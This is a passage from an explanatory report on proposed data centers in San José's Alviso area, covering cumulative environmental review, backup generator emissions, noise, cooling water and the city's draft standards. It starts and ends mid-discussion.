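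When a report finds that the combined effect is significant, the agency must still decide whether the new project's share of it is "cumulatively considerable". If it decides the share is small enough, the developer may not have to do anything more. Several projects could each pass this test while the combined effect keeps growing, which is close to York's objection to separate studies.

The air pollution test at Great Oaks South shows how much the choice of area matters. The commission used thresholds that the air district had published in 2017:

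| Measure | Limit for one project | Limit for all local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Added cancer risk | 10 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Fine particles, annual average | 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter | 0.8 micrograms per cubic meter |

Both limits apply within 1,000 feet of the property. Suppose three data centers each added 0.29 micrograms of fine particles at the same home. Each would pass the individual test, but their total of 0.87 would exceed the combined limit. But if the sites were half a mile apart, none would fall within another's 1,000-foot zone, so the combined test would not add them together.

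The test uses a short distance because exhaust thins out as it travels, and three separate sites would rarely have their greatest effect on the same home. But it is less suited to a regional blackout, when hundreds of large engines across Alviso could run at once. Sarvey's objection at Great Oaks South was partly about this kind of emergency.

Reviews can also leave out equipment that several projects share. At Great Oaks South, the commission reviewed the underground power lines to PG&E's new Santa Teresa substation but not the substation itself, which already had its own approvals and would serve other customers. This division was reasonable, but residents who want to know the full effect of a data center and its power supply have to read more than one study.

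Researchers at Santa Clara University and the policy nonprofit Next 10 found many gaps in how environmental reviews of California data centers treat water use, Local News Matters reported. They blamed uneven legal requirements, which make it hard to predict the effect of new projects.

### Where the 1.2 gigawatts come from

York asked for a cumulative study of Alviso "before you add 1.2 gigawatts", but The Santa Clara did not list the projects behind her figure. The known projects in Alviso fall well short of it, but adding others in the north of the city gets much closer:

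| Project | Power | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alviso-Milpitas Road | 99 MW | 99 MW |
| Prologis, data centers and factories | About 496 MW | 595 MW |
| Google, Disk Drive | 250 MW | 845 MW |
| Goodman Group, Trimble Road | 97.3 MW | 942 MW |
| Microsoft, Orchard Parkway | 97.8 MW | 1,040 MW |
| STACK, Fortune Drive | 91 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Holger Way (estimated from its floor area) | 17 to 24 MW | About 1,150 MW |

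York's figure is therefore plausible for northern San José as a whole but about 40 percent too high for the known projects in Alviso. She gave The Santa Clara a map from a meeting for all of District 4, which covers more than Alviso, so her figure may include projects elsewhere in the district. It may also include proposals that are not yet public.

These figures are also maximum loads. If every site used the same share of its maximum as Microsoft expects to, the total would be about 900 megawatts instead of 1,150. A study should examine both levels, because the sites' use of electricity and cooling water depends mostly on everyday demand, while the number of generators they need depends on the maximum.

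### What a single study would add

The city could carry out the study York wants as a program environmental impact report, which CEQA allows for a group of related projects. Unlike the separate reports, it would apply the same assumptions to every site. It could model a blackout in which all the generators run at the same time, add up the demand for recycled water, and map the loss of owl habitat across Alviso.

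The program report could also compare options that no single developer controls, such as capping total generator capacity, building a shared battery system, or leaving part of the wastewater land undeveloped. Later reports could then refer to it and focus on each site's details, which would save developers some work.

A health impact assessment would start with the people who live near a data center, including their ages, existing illnesses and current exposure to pollution, whereas a CEQA review starts with physical changes to the environment and determines whether they cross a threshold. A health assessment can consider noise, traffic and exhaust together, as well as benefits such as jobs. California does not generally require one for a data center, and its recommendations would not bind the city unless the council adopted them.

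A cumulative study would be useful in Alviso because residents already live near a wastewater plant, a power plant and a highway. The same amount of exhaust could do more harm there than in a place with cleaner air and healthier residents. But Alviso's population is small, so changes in illness rates would be hard to measure. The study would have to rely mostly on exposure models and research from other places.

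Either study would need information the city does not fully have. Google has not publicly settled the dispute over what its buildings are for, and Prologis has not submitted detailed plans. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that data center owners are rarely forthcoming and recommends that the state require them to report their peak demand, electricity use and use of backup generators. San José could ask developers for the same information before starting a study.

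### The city's position, and the likely time and cost

By early December, the city had not publicly committed to a combined study of Alviso. When The Santa Clara sent questions, Councilmember David Cohen's office pointed to its meetings with residents but did not address York's request. The instructions that a council committee gave staff in June, which the city has published, call for standards on energy, water, air quality and noise, but not for a study of the projects' combined effects.

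The city's best argument against a separate study is that CEQA already requires the review of each large project to account for nearby projects. Standards that limit pollution at every site would also reduce the total, and could do so sooner than a study. But they would not limit the number of sites, so the city would still not know how much development Alviso could take.

Past reviews give a rough idea of how long a combined study would take. The Great Oaks South report took nine months from the first notice to the final version. Microsoft's Alviso project took two years and eight months from application to certification. The company's Orchard Parkway application from 2022 was still under review in July 2026. A combined study would cover more sites in less detail, so 12 to 18 months is a reasonable guess. A health assessment could run at the same time.

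The city does not appear to have published a cost estimate for a cumulative study. Large impact reports often cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a study of this size could cost more than $1 million. By the city's estimates, a single 99-megawatt data center would pay $1 million in taxes in about two to four months. The city could also ask developers to share the cost.

Delay could be much more expensive than the study, but it would affect each project differently. Microsoft already has its city permit and is building. Google would probably lose time, because PG&E planned to start building Google's connection in January 2027. Prologis has the least to lose, since it has no permit application in Alviso and faces a long wait for power anyway. The city owns the land that Prologis wants, so it could require a combined study before agreeing to a deal, even if the council rejects a long moratorium.

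## Air pollution, noise and water use

Residents who want a combined study worry mainly about generator exhaust, noise and water. These problems are linked because a data center that cools its servers with air uses little water but needs more fans and more electricity, and therefore more backup power.

### What backup engines emit

A diesel engine burns fuel at such high temperatures that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs. In sunlight, nitrogen oxides help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and they can react with other gases to make fine particles. The exhaust also contains soot, which can cause cancer.

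Diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times as much nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity as a modern gas power plant, according to *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). A catalyst system and a soot filter can remove most of the pollution. The catalyst system sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Under the federal tiers for engines, a large Tier 2 generator may emit about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour, while a Tier 4 generator may emit 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides.

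Since late 2020, the Bay Area's air district has generally required new standby diesel engines of 1,000 horsepower or more to meet Tier 4 emission levels. It limits the added cancer risk from a new project to 10 in a million, or 6 in a million in neighborhoods that already have heavy pollution. State law allows up to 50 hours of testing per engine per year, and permits can set a lower figure. In May 2026 the district allowed Microsoft 42 hours for a diesel generator in Alviso and 26 for each of two diesel fire pumps, according to CEQAnet.

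San José can add its own conditions. For one data center, it required nitrogen oxide emissions from testing to stay below 54 pounds a day and 10 tons a year, the air district's thresholds for a significant effect.

Diesel is the usual fuel at San José's data centers, but Microsoft's site mostly uses gas. The details about STACK come from the project's impact report, the *STACK Trade Zone Park EIR*.

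| Site | Backup engines | Fuel and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks Boulevard (Equinix) | 36 large, 3 small | Diesel, with filters on all and catalysts on the large engines |
| Fortune Drive (STACK) | 36 of 3 MW, 3 of 1 MW | Diesel |
| Alviso-Milpitas Road (Microsoft) | 224 of 0.45 MW, plus 2 diesel generators and 2 diesel fire pumps | Mainly natural gas |
| Trimble Road (Goodman Group) | 21 | Not on the city's list |
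| Rue Ferrari | Not on the city's list | Not on the city's list |

The City of San José describes Microsoft's fuel as renewable natural gas, which comes from sources such as landfills and farms. Using it may help the climate, but it burns like other natural gas, so it pollutes the air in Alviso just as much.

Gas engines emit much less soot than diesel engines without filters. But Microsoft's may run for up to 509 hours a year, mostly under PG&E's program for power shortages. At full output for that long, the 140 engines authorized in 2025 would generate about 32,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 14 times as much as a year of tests at Equinix's site, so they would have to be that many times cleaner per kilowatt-hour to emit no more than those tests. Actual use is likely to be far below the maximum, but using gas doesn't by itself guarantee lower total emissions.

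### A year of generator tests

The best public figures are for Equinix's site on Great Oaks Boulevard, in the California Energy Commission's *Commission Final Decision* (2021). The company would test one engine at a time. State staff expected that each engine would rarely need more than 12 hours of testing a year, below the 20-hour limit Equinix had proposed.

An estimate of the nitrogen oxides from those tests needs several assumptions:

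- All 39 engines run for the same number of hours, at their full peak rating. In 20 hours they would generate 2,370 megawatt-hours.
- Without working catalysts, they emit about 6.2 grams per kilowatt-hour, the rate implied by the state's own total of 16.24 tons a year.
- With working catalysts, the 36 large engines emit 0.67 grams, the Tier 4 limit. The three small engines have no catalysts and still emit 6.2 grams.

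| Testing per engine per year | Catalysts not working | Catalysts working throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 9.7 tons | 1.2 tons |
| 20 hours | 16.2 tons | 1.9 tons |
| 50 hours, the most state law allows | 40.6 tons | 4.8 tons |

The true figure should fall between the two columns, because a catalyst does little until the exhaust heats it. If the catalyst stayed cold for the first 15 minutes of each one-hour test, 20 hours of testing would emit about 5.5 tons, and 12 hours about 3.3 tons. The state used the higher rate to be cautious. Its total exceeded the 10-ton threshold, so the air district was to require Equinix to offset the full amount.

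Soot is a smaller problem at this site. The state estimated that the tests would release about 112 pounds of fine particles a year. In its model, they added at most 0.013 micrograms per cubic meter to the annual average nearby. The background level at a San José monitoring station was already 12.9, above the state limit of 12, so the tests would raise it by at most about 0.1 percent.

Nitrogen dioxide came much closer to its limit. The model predicted a one-hour peak of 291 micrograms per cubic meter, including background pollution, on the worst day for the worst-placed generator. The state limit is 339. The prediction covers only one generator, and an outage could require dozens.

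### What happens in an outage

Robert Sarvey, the project's main opponent, argued that running several engines for hours would probably break the one-hour limit. The commission replied that he had no evidence for this. Staff had refused to model an outage because they would have had to guess its length, the weather, the time of day, the data center's load and which engines would run. They also found that none of California's 35 local air districts normally requires such modeling for emergency engines.

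Staff could have modeled a range of cases, even though no single model run could predict a real outage. The air district had asked for roughly this when it suggested showing "various potential scenarios". Sarvey's inference isn't proven either. The engines stand in six separate yards, so their plumes would not all reach the same place, and their catalysts would be hot for most of a long outage. It is still unclear whether a blackout would push nitrogen dioxide above the limit near Great Oaks Boulevard.

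Outages have been rare. Two other Equinix data centers nearby each ran their generators for a total of one hour between 2016 and September 2020. PG&E's records show no outages from 2007 to 2020 on the lines that supply the new site.

Sarvey preferred a wider survey by the air district, which covered September 2019 to September 2020. Of the 45 data centers that gave information, 20 (44 percent) had run generators for reasons other than testing or maintenance. Much of this use occurred during the heat waves and power shortages of August and September 2020, and state staff considered that summer unrepresentative.

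At the 20 sites that ran generators, the engines operated for 0.07 percent of the available time. Sarvey calculated that this was 6.65 hours per engine, and the commission objected that he had not supported the figure. But it follows from the survey, because 13 months is 9,504 hours and 0.07 percent of that is 6.65.

The commission's analysis is weak on the worst few hours of pollution, but the same figure supports its analysis of annual pollution. Adding 6.65 hours to the expected 12 hours of testing gives 18.65 hours, which is within the 20 that the state assumed.

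### Could batteries replace the diesels?

Batteries produce no exhaust, and data centers already use them to supply power in the short gap before the generators start. Replacing the generators with batteries is much harder. Equinix's fuel tanks hold enough diesel to run the site at its maximum load for at least 30 hours. A battery would have to store about 2,970 megawatt-hours to do the same, making it one of the largest in the world.

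A smaller battery could still avoid most emergency use of the diesel generators. In the air district's survey, the average event lasted about five hours, and a 495-megawatt-hour battery could power the site for that long even at maximum load. The company would probably keep some generators for longer outages and would have to continue testing them.

In 2021 the state commission's staff rejected batteries and fuel cells for Great Oaks Boulevard as infeasible and insufficiently proven. Battery costs have fallen since then. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, who worked on *The Unpaid Toll*, has urged California to encourage long-duration batteries in place of diesel generators. He did so in *California data center emissions tripled from 2019 to 2023*, Next 10's announcement of his report on the state's data centers.

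### The asthma estimate from Virginia

The best-known health figure in the debate, 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year, comes from Ren's group and is for northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. KQED reported it to local listeners in *How the Bay Area's AI Boom Is Fueling a Dirty Energy Dilemma*, a story about Equinix's construction site in San José.

Nobody counted these cases. Han and colleagues calculated them in four steps:

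1. They added up the pollution that Virginia's permits allow data center generators to emit, including about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 600 tons of fine particles a year.
2. They assumed that the generators actually emitted 10 percent of that.
3. They entered the result in COBRA, a screening model from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, which estimates how pollution spreads from county to county.
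4. COBRA applied the findings of earlier health research to estimate the resulting illnesses and deaths and put a price on them.

The result was 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms, 13 to 19 deaths, and $220 million to $300 million in costs each year, spread over many states. In COBRA, a "case" of asthma symptoms is one episode, such as a day when someone needs an inhaler, so the figure does not mean that 14,000 people developed asthma.

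The second step attracted the most criticism. In the blog post *Overestimating data center public health costs*, Mytton objected that the paper had not published the calculations behind the 10 percent. He pointed out that a monthly test of one or two hours adds up to only 12 to 24 hours a year. Many permits allow far more hours than that, so actual emissions could be a small fraction of the permitted amount.

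He was right to ask for the calculations, but the assumption was not far off. Actual emissions in Virginia were about 7 percent of the permitted amount, according to a later version of the paper. The model's results are roughly proportional to emissions, so 7 percent would mean about 9,800 cases of asthma symptoms instead of 14,000.

Even "actual" emissions are usually calculated from how long the engines ran and how much fuel they burned. Damian Pitt and colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University used state data of this kind, along with permitted emissions, to map the pollution from 138 data centers in northern Virginia. They found that generator emissions rose substantially between 2015 and 2023, according to the university's Wilder School. The American Lung Association (2026) compares clusters of generators in that region to small power plants, but it bases the comparison on what their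 permits allow.

The later version of Han and colleagues' paper, retitled *Health-Informed Computing*, covers the whole country in more detail. It estimates that data centers' generators caused $0.5 billion in health costs in 2023 and that the power plants supplying data centers caused $6.2 billion. Together these came to 1.3 percent of the health costs of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings, which the researchers call a relatively low burden nationally. They expect the total to reach $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028.

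California's electricity is cleaner than Virginia's. Health costs from generating power for the state's data centers could fall by $14.1 million between 2023 and 2028, even if the data centers use 49 percent more electricity, according to UC Riverside (2025). That forecast assumes slow growth and the retirement of more gas plants. Health costs from the data centers' own generators would keep rising if the generators emitted 10 percent of what their permits allow. Next 10's high estimate of the total health costs from California's data centers is $266 million a year by 2028.

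The Virginia figures allow a very rough estimate for San José. The 14,000 cases correspond to about 1,300 tons of nitrogen oxides. At the same ratio, Equinix's 1.9 to 16.2 tons would cause about 20 to 175 cases a year across the region. The upper figure is probably too high, because the tests would emit very little soot and the offsets should prevent some cases elsewhere. But the Bay Area's weather and population differ from Virginia's, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

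COBRA estimates effects only for whole counties, so it also can't be used to identify the most affected neighborhoods. In Alviso, the most important question is how much the exhaust would affect the few thousand people who live closest. Answering that would require a local exposure model like the one for Great Oaks Boulevard, but covering all the nearby sites. Neither the city nor the state appears to have measured illness around San José's data centers.

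### Audible noise

Mimi Patterson has lived in Santa Teresa, the neighborhood near Equinix's site, for 26 years. She told KQED that she could hear noise from the site and had noticed more dust. Crews were still clearing land and building at the time, so her account describes the effects of construction. State staff expected the loudest work to raise sound levels by up to 5 decibels at the nearest homes and 15 at neighboring businesses. Equinix planned to build in three phases over more than four years.

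A finished data center makes a steadier sound. Fans and chillers run day and night, transformers hum at 120 hertz, and generators are loud during tests. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud.

San José's limits depend on what is next door:

| Neighboring property | Limit for a data center's noise |
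|---|---|
| Homes and public uses | 55 decibels |
| Commercial | 60 decibels |
| Industrial | 70 decibels |

The noise limit for homes applies to a 24-hour average, with 10 decibels added to any sound at night, so a machine that runs steadily around the clock must stay below about 49 decibels. Generators running during an outage are exempt.

At the Great Oaks Boulevard site, a model predicted that one generator running under full load would produce at most 50 decibels at nearby homes. The nearest home is 640 feet away, and the existing nighttime level there was 55 decibels. Decibels do not add like ordinary numbers, so the combined level would be about 56, a difference few people would notice. At the nearest businesses, the predicted level was 58 decibels, below the limit of 60.

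The noise would be much louder during an outage, with all 36 engines running together. At equal distances, 36 identical engines produce nearly 16 decibels more than one, so if one engine reached 45 decibels at someone's home, all 36 would reach about 61. The city's noise limit would not apply during the outage.

The usual way of measuring sound also understates a hum. Cities use A-weighted decibels, which give low-pitched sounds less weight because human ears are less sensitive to them. This takes about 17 decibels off a transformer's hum, so a 60-decibel hum counts as 43. Most people can hear that clearly, and a constant tone tends to be more annoying than traffic noise at the same level. A data center could therefore comply with the noise limit and still keep some neighbors awake.

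The predictions for Great Oaks Boulevard are less reassuring about other sites. Downtown, people would live beside a data center rather than 640 feet from it, and vibration could reach them through the ground. Parts of Alviso may be quieter at night than Santa Teresa, which would make the same hum easier to hear.

Noise measurements from people's homes would be better evidence than a model, but San José does not appear to have published any. Complaints elsewhere suggest that data center noise can be a real problem. Chandler, Arizona, tightened its data center rules in 2022 after years of complaints about humming. San José could require each operator to measure its noise after opening, both at night and during generator tests, and to report low frequencies separately.

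### Infrasound

Some opponents of data centers also worry about infrasound, sound below about 20 hertz. People can hear or feel it only when it is very strong. At 10 hertz, a tone has to reach nearly 100 decibels before a typical person notices it. Large fans and engines produce some infrasound, as do wind, traffic and ocean waves. There are few published measurements of it near data centers.

The best controlled experiments on infrasound come from research on wind turbines. In 2023 researchers at the Woolcock Institute in Sydney reported on 37 adults who were sensitive to noise but otherwise healthy. Each stayed in a sleep laboratory three times for 72 hours, with infrasound during one stay, silent loudspeakers during another, and recorded traffic noise during the third. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who dealt with them knew when the infrasound was on. The infrasound did not measurably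 affect sleep, mood, blood pressure or other signs of health. The traffic noise made sleep slightly worse.

Expectations alone can cause symptoms. In a 2014 experiment in New Zealand, 54 volunteers listened to ten minutes of infrasound and ten minutes of silence that they believed was infrasound. Those who had first watched a video about infrasound's supposed dangers reported more symptoms during both sessions, so infrasound did not cause their discomfort.

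These experiments are fairly strong evidence that weak infrasound doesn't make people ill within days. They can't rule out an effect after years of exposure or in people who are already sick, and data centers may produce a different pattern of sound from turbines. Still, a resident who loses sleep near a data center is much more likely to be reacting to a hum they can hear than to infrasound. Mojadad wrote of sleepless nights and "low-frequency noise", which includes audible hum as well as infrasound.

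### How cooling uses water

Water absorbs a lot of heat when it evaporates. A data center that removed all its heat by evaporation would use about 9,400 gallons a day for each megawatt of equipment. Most use less, because cool outside air can remove some of the heat.

The main methods differ in how much electricity they need. The last column gives rough engineering figures for warm weather:

| Method | How the heat leaves | Water used on site | Electricity for cooling, per 100 MW of servers |
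|---|---|---|---|
| Air cooling | Fans blow outside air over coils, usually with help from chillers | Very little | 20 to 35 MW |
| Evaporative cooling with drinking water | Water evaporates in towers or chillers | High on hot days | 10 to 20 MW |
| Evaporative cooling with recycled water | The same | The same amount or more, but little drinking water | 10 to 20 MW, plus a little for treatment |
| Closed loop | Sealed pipes carry the heat to one of the systems above | Depends on that system | Depends on that system |

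The sealed pipes in a closed-loop cooling system lose almost no water, but they only move heat from the servers to other equipment, which may cool itself by evaporating water. A developer's promise to use a closed loop therefore doesn't show that a data center will save water unless the developer also says how the heat leaves the building.

The state's 100-megawatt threshold gives developers a reason to prefer evaporative cooling. If air cooling takes 30 megawatts for every 100 that the servers use, a 99-megawatt site has about 76 megawatts left for servers. If evaporative cooling takes 15, the site has about 86, and the company can rent out the extra 10 megawatts of computing. Equinix and STACK chose air cooling anyway, which saves water but uses more electricity and probably makes more fan noise.

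### How much the San José sites would use

The city's most specific water figure is for the 49-megawatt research site at 5853 Rue Ferrari. The site will have evaporative chillers and use drinking water, according to the City of San José's *5853 Rue Ferrari Project*. The city expects it to need 26,360 gallons a day, or 29.55 acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an area about the size of a football field one foot deep, according to Next 10's *The Intersection of Data Center Development, Water Availability, and Environmental Justice* (2026).

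The site would use as much water as about 90 to 130 homes, assuming each household uses 200 to 300 gallons a day. The city calls this increase in water use very small, at about 0.017 percent of the water in the San Jose Water Company's service area. The site could also use as much electricity as 37,000 to 49,000 homes, based on conversion rates quoted in San José.

The permit file's estimate of average daily water use may be too low if the site runs near its maximum. Removing 49 megawatts of heat by evaporation alone would take about 460,000 gallons a day, more than 17 times the city's figure. The site could plausibly use less water if it needs evaporation only on warm days or runs well below 49 megawatts, but the accuracy of the city's figure depends on the assumptions behind it.

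A proposed 330-megawatt data center in the desert of Imperial County would need 750,000 gallons of water a day, according to Inside Climate News' *California Will Soon Have More Than 300 Data Centers*. That is about 2,300 gallons per megawatt, four times the rate at Rue Ferrari, though Imperial County is much hotter.

Annual averages also don't show peak demand. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when homes and parks need more too. One large data center can need over a million gallons on a summer day. A utility has to build pipes and pumps for that peak, even if the yearly total is modest.

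The range for the whole city is just as wide. The known projects in northern San José could draw about 1,150 megawatts. At Rue Ferrari's rate, they would use about 0.6 million gallons of water a day, or 0.4 percent of the local supply implied by the city's percentage. If they removed all their heat by evaporation, they would use nearly 11 million gallons a day, or 7 percent. The upper figure is unrealistic because STACK's site uses air cooling and other sites would use recycled water. But whether the projects use a trivial or a serious amount of water depends on how developers choose to cool them.

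In a San José Spotlight report republished by Piedmont Exedra, a city representative said that every data center project has to complete a water assessment. Ellina Yin asked in the same report for assessments of the projects' combined effect on water. Separate assessments can find enough water for each project without testing whether there is enough for all of them in a drought.

### Recycled water and what goes down the drain

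Microsoft will cool its Alviso site with recycled water, which is treated sewage clean enough for cooling and irrigation but not for drinking. The project needs a new pipe to bring the water in, according to the California Energy Commission's *San Jose Data Center EIR*. The commission's *Notice of Preparation of a Draft Environmental Impact Report* describes recycled water storage in Microsoft's plans for Orchard Parkway as well.

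Treated sewage is plentiful. The regional wastewater plant in Alviso handles roughly 100 million gallons a day and releases most of it into the bay. At the 77 megawatts Microsoft expects to use, its site would consume about 720,000 gallons on a day when evaporation removed all the heat, which is less than 1 percent of the plant's flow.

The tighter limits on recycled water are treatment, storage and pipes. Only part of the plant's water gets the extra treatment that reuse requires, and demand for that water peaks in summer, when golf courses and parks irrigate. The recycled supply can also fail, so a data center needs storage or a second source. If that source is drinking water, the city should ask how often the data center would use it and whether it could do so in a drought.

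Evaporation also leaves salt and minerals behind. To stop these from clogging the equipment, operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, they drain one gallon for every three that evaporate. Recycled water starts out saltier, so they may have to drain it sooner. At twice the original concentration, they drain a gallon for every gallon that evaporates, and the site needs 50% more water than it would at four times.

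The drained water normally goes into the sewer, along with chemicals that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. San José can require a permit for industrial discharges and set limits on metals and other pollutants. The wastewater plant removes much of the pollution, but ordinary treatment does not remove dissolved salt. Some of the salt returns in the recycled water, and more goes to the bay.

One data center would make little difference to a plant of that size, but several in Alviso could make the recycled water noticeably saltier for everyone who uses it, including the data centers. The city could reduce the salt by blending in highly purified water from the purification center next to Microsoft's site, which removes salt with fine membranes. This process uses electricity and produces a concentrated brine that also needs disposal.

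## The city's proposed standards

Until now, developers have largely chosen whether to cool a data center with drinking water or recycled water. San José's proposed standards would limit that choice and several others. Just before the council's vote, KQED reported that the standards would require renewable power, recycled water or low-water cooling, sound dampeners, and fees for affordable housing, "among other rules". Focal News reported that they would also cap emissions and noise.

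Neither summary gives the specific limits in tons, decibels or dollars. State and local laws already cover several of the same subjects, so the standards would give residents new protection only where they go beyond those laws.

### From a committee's direction to a draft

The instructions for the standards were public two weeks before the committee adopted them on June 10. tldrgov's *Joint Meeting for the Rules and Open Government Committee* (2026), a summary of the May 27 agenda, contains the same wording that the City of San José later posted as the adopted version. According to the memo behind them, quoted by Local News Matters (2026), the public response to recent proposals had shown the need for a different approach.

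The committee asked for "uniform standards and best practices", a phrase that covers both binding rules and advice. The committee also told staff to support state bills such as Senate Bill 887, which would help cities provide recycled water pipes, cleaner energy and transmission lines for data centers.

San Jose Inside published the timetable. Listening sessions would start on August 19, followed by small working sessions and roundtables with residents, unions, environmental advocates and developers through September. Staff would then write the standards, brief the council, and show the community a final draft in the fall. Residents were criticizing a draft by mid-October, so they had at least seven weeks to respond before the vote.

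The published accounts show how the contents developed:

| Subject | June direction | November accounts | December accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Reduce the effects of energy use and sourcing | Carbon-neutral or clean power | Renewable or clean power |
| Cooling | Rely less on drinking water | Not mentioned | Recycled water or low-water cooling |
| Generators | Reduce effects on air quality | Not mentioned | Cap on emissions |
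| Noise | Reduce effects | Not mentioned | Cap on noise, sound dampeners |
| Sewer | Protect water quality | Monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Usage reports | Not mentioned | Regular reports on water and power | Not mentioned |
| Public notice | A clear, consistent process | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Labor | Not mentioned | Union labor | Not mentioned |
| Payments | Not mentioned | Housing, public space, lower energy bills | Affordable housing and "energy reliability" fees |

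The standards may also cover subjects missing from the last column, because KQED's list was partial. The clearest change from the June direction is the addition of payments and labor terms.

### Which projects the standards would cover

The June direction applied only to data centers. By the first listening session, the city was writing standards for data centers and large energy projects of 20 megawatts or more, according to Govly (2026). If the final standards keep that scope, they would apply to Google's 250-megawatt project on Disk Drive whether the city called its buildings data centers or research facilities.

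A 20-megawatt threshold could also influence design, as the state's generator thresholds seem to. If it also applied to data centers, a developer could avoid the standards by asking for 19 megawatts. A project the size of Holger Way could be above or below the threshold.

Linda Hutchins-Knowles of Mothers Out Front wanted a moratorium while the city wrote the standards. "We don't want to grandfather in any projects before they're in place," she told San José Spotlight. Mahan responded in November with the pause. He told KQED he wanted everyone "held to the same high standards".

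Her concern was reasonable, but most of the planned capacity was still unapproved. The city had approved about 340 megawatts at Great Oaks Boulevard, Fortune Drive, Rue Ferrari and Microsoft's Alviso site, plus Holger Way. Unapproved projects totaled about 1,040 megawatts, excluding the three downtown data centers, whose power demand is not on the city's list. If the standards apply to pending applications, they would cover about three quarters of the known total.

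California law generally allows a city to apply new standards to pending projects. A developer usually gains the right to build under the old rules only after obtaining a building permit and doing substantial work in reliance on it, although a development agreement with the city can protect a project from later changes. The August proposal to recheck pending projects was consistent with this. It is less clear whether the new fees would apply to those projects, because Mahan and his allies promised to charge the fees on "any future projects".

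### Requirements or hopes

"I really think the standards need to be requirements, not hopes," Hutchins-Knowles said. She had some reason for concern, since the June memo called for a flexible framework. By December, KQED was describing rules that would "mandate" certain equipment and "set the floor" for projects, which suggests that developers would have to meet them and that the city could ask for more.

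How binding the standards are will depend on whether the council puts them in the zoning code or adopts them as a policy. The planning director must apply the zoning code, and a developer can depart from it only where it allows an exception. The director has more discretion in applying a policy. The planning commission's hearing suggests that at least part of the package changes the zoning code, because such changes normally go to the commission first.

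A rule that requires recycled water "where feasible" could let a developer use drinking water if a new pipe would be expensive. A stronger rule would define when a pipe is too expensive and require a public decision on each exception.

David Cohen, the councilmember for Alviso, described the standards more modestly than Mayor Mahan did. He told San José Spotlight that their purpose was to make sure "the public is aware of what it is that we expect", since the city was already asking developers to do most of it. If he is right, the standards would make current practice enforceable but change new projects less than Mahan's description implies.

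### Renewable, clean or carbon-neutral power

Reporters variously called the electricity required by the rule "renewable," "clean" and "carbon-neutral," but these terms have different meanings. In California, renewable power comes mainly from solar, wind, geothermal and small hydroelectric plants. Clean power usually also includes nuclear plants and large dams. Carbon-neutral is the loosest term, because a company might use power from gas plants and pay for emission cuts elsewhere. The change from "carbon-neutral" in November to "renewable" in December would make the rule stricter if it reflects the text of the rules and not just reporters' word choice.

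The standards' effect also depends on whether a data center must match its electricity use with clean power over a year or in every hour. Under annual matching, the usual method, a company buys one renewable energy certificate for each megawatt-hour it uses, regardless of what hour the renewable power was generated. Hourly matching requires the clean power to be generated in the same hour that the data center uses electricity.

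Take a 99-megawatt data center that runs at a steady 70 percent of its maximum and uses about 607 million kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose it buys certificates for the same amount of solar power, all generated during ten hours of the day:

| Time of day | Data center's use per year | Matched by solar in the same hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sunny hours | 253 million kWh | 253 million kWh |
| Other 14 hours | 354 million kWh | None |

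This data center counts as 100 percent renewable under annual matching, but only 42 percent when matched hour by hour. Gas plants may supply much of the rest. The data center would need about 970 megawatt-hours from batteries every night to cover the other 14 hours of the day with stored solar power. Wind and geothermal power would reduce the amount of storage needed.

The summaries don't make clear which method San José would use. Annual matching is easier for a developer to meet and for the city to check, since staff would only need proof of the certificates. But it does less for the climate, particularly if the certificates come from plants that would have operated anyway.

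Data centers could comply by buying from San José Clean Energy, the city's electricity supplier, which buys power for most local homes and businesses while PG&E delivers it. Besides its standard mix, San José Clean Energy offers TotalGreen, a plan that is 100 percent renewable on an annual basis. The supplier would need to sign large new contracts to serve many data centers this way.

State law requires electricity suppliers to reach 60 percent renewable power by 2030 and all retail electricity to come from renewable or other carbon-free sources by 2045. A San José rule based on annual matching would therefore mostly speed up a change the state already requires. None of these methods would reduce the exhaust from generators in Alviso.

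### Cooling and sewer monitoring

The cooling rule would have made little difference to the three data centers on the city's approved list, because their air cooling or recycled water would probably comply. It might have changed the plans for the research building at 5853 Rue Ferrari, which call for cooling with drinking water. This is another reason it matters whether the standards cover large energy-use projects.

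Even Rue Ferrari might meet the standard, depending on what counts as "low-water". The city expects it to use about 540 gallons a day per megawatt, a small fraction of what fully evaporative cooling would use. A developer could reasonably call that low-water, but at that rate a 99-megawatt data center would use about 53,000 gallons of drinking water a day.

A good rule would limit water use in gallons per megawatt, both over a year and on the hottest day. It would also cover the backup supply a site uses when recycled water is unavailable.

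Sewer monitoring responds to another of Hutchins-Knowles's concerns, that chemicals from data centers could contaminate drinking water. Chemicals are unlikely to reach drinking water through the sewer, because cooling water drained there goes to the wastewater plant in Alviso and then mostly into the bay. Monitoring would mainly protect the plant, the bay and customers who use recycled water. Diesel from a leaking tank could reach groundwater, a source of local drinking water, but sewer tests would not detect the leak.

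The amount of wastewater to monitor depends on the cooling system. An air-cooled site sends little cooling water to the sewer. Microsoft's Alviso site might drain 240,000 to 720,000 gallons on a day when it removed all its heat by evaporation, depending on how many times it reused the water. The city already regulates industrial discharges, so it could readily add tests for salt, metals and treatment chemicals.

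### Generators and noise

Mahan argued in November that San José had to act because neither the state nor the federal government had set standards for the industry, Focal News reported. His claim is too broad, because federal, state and regional rules already limit generators' emissions and testing. The diesel generator that the district approved for Microsoft in May 2026 will have a soot filter and a catalyst system, according to CEQAnet.

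A city rule requiring clean engines would therefore add little, but a cap on total emissions could add more. If the new cap matched the 54 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day that San José has already set for one data center's tests, its effect would depend on how the city estimated emissions:

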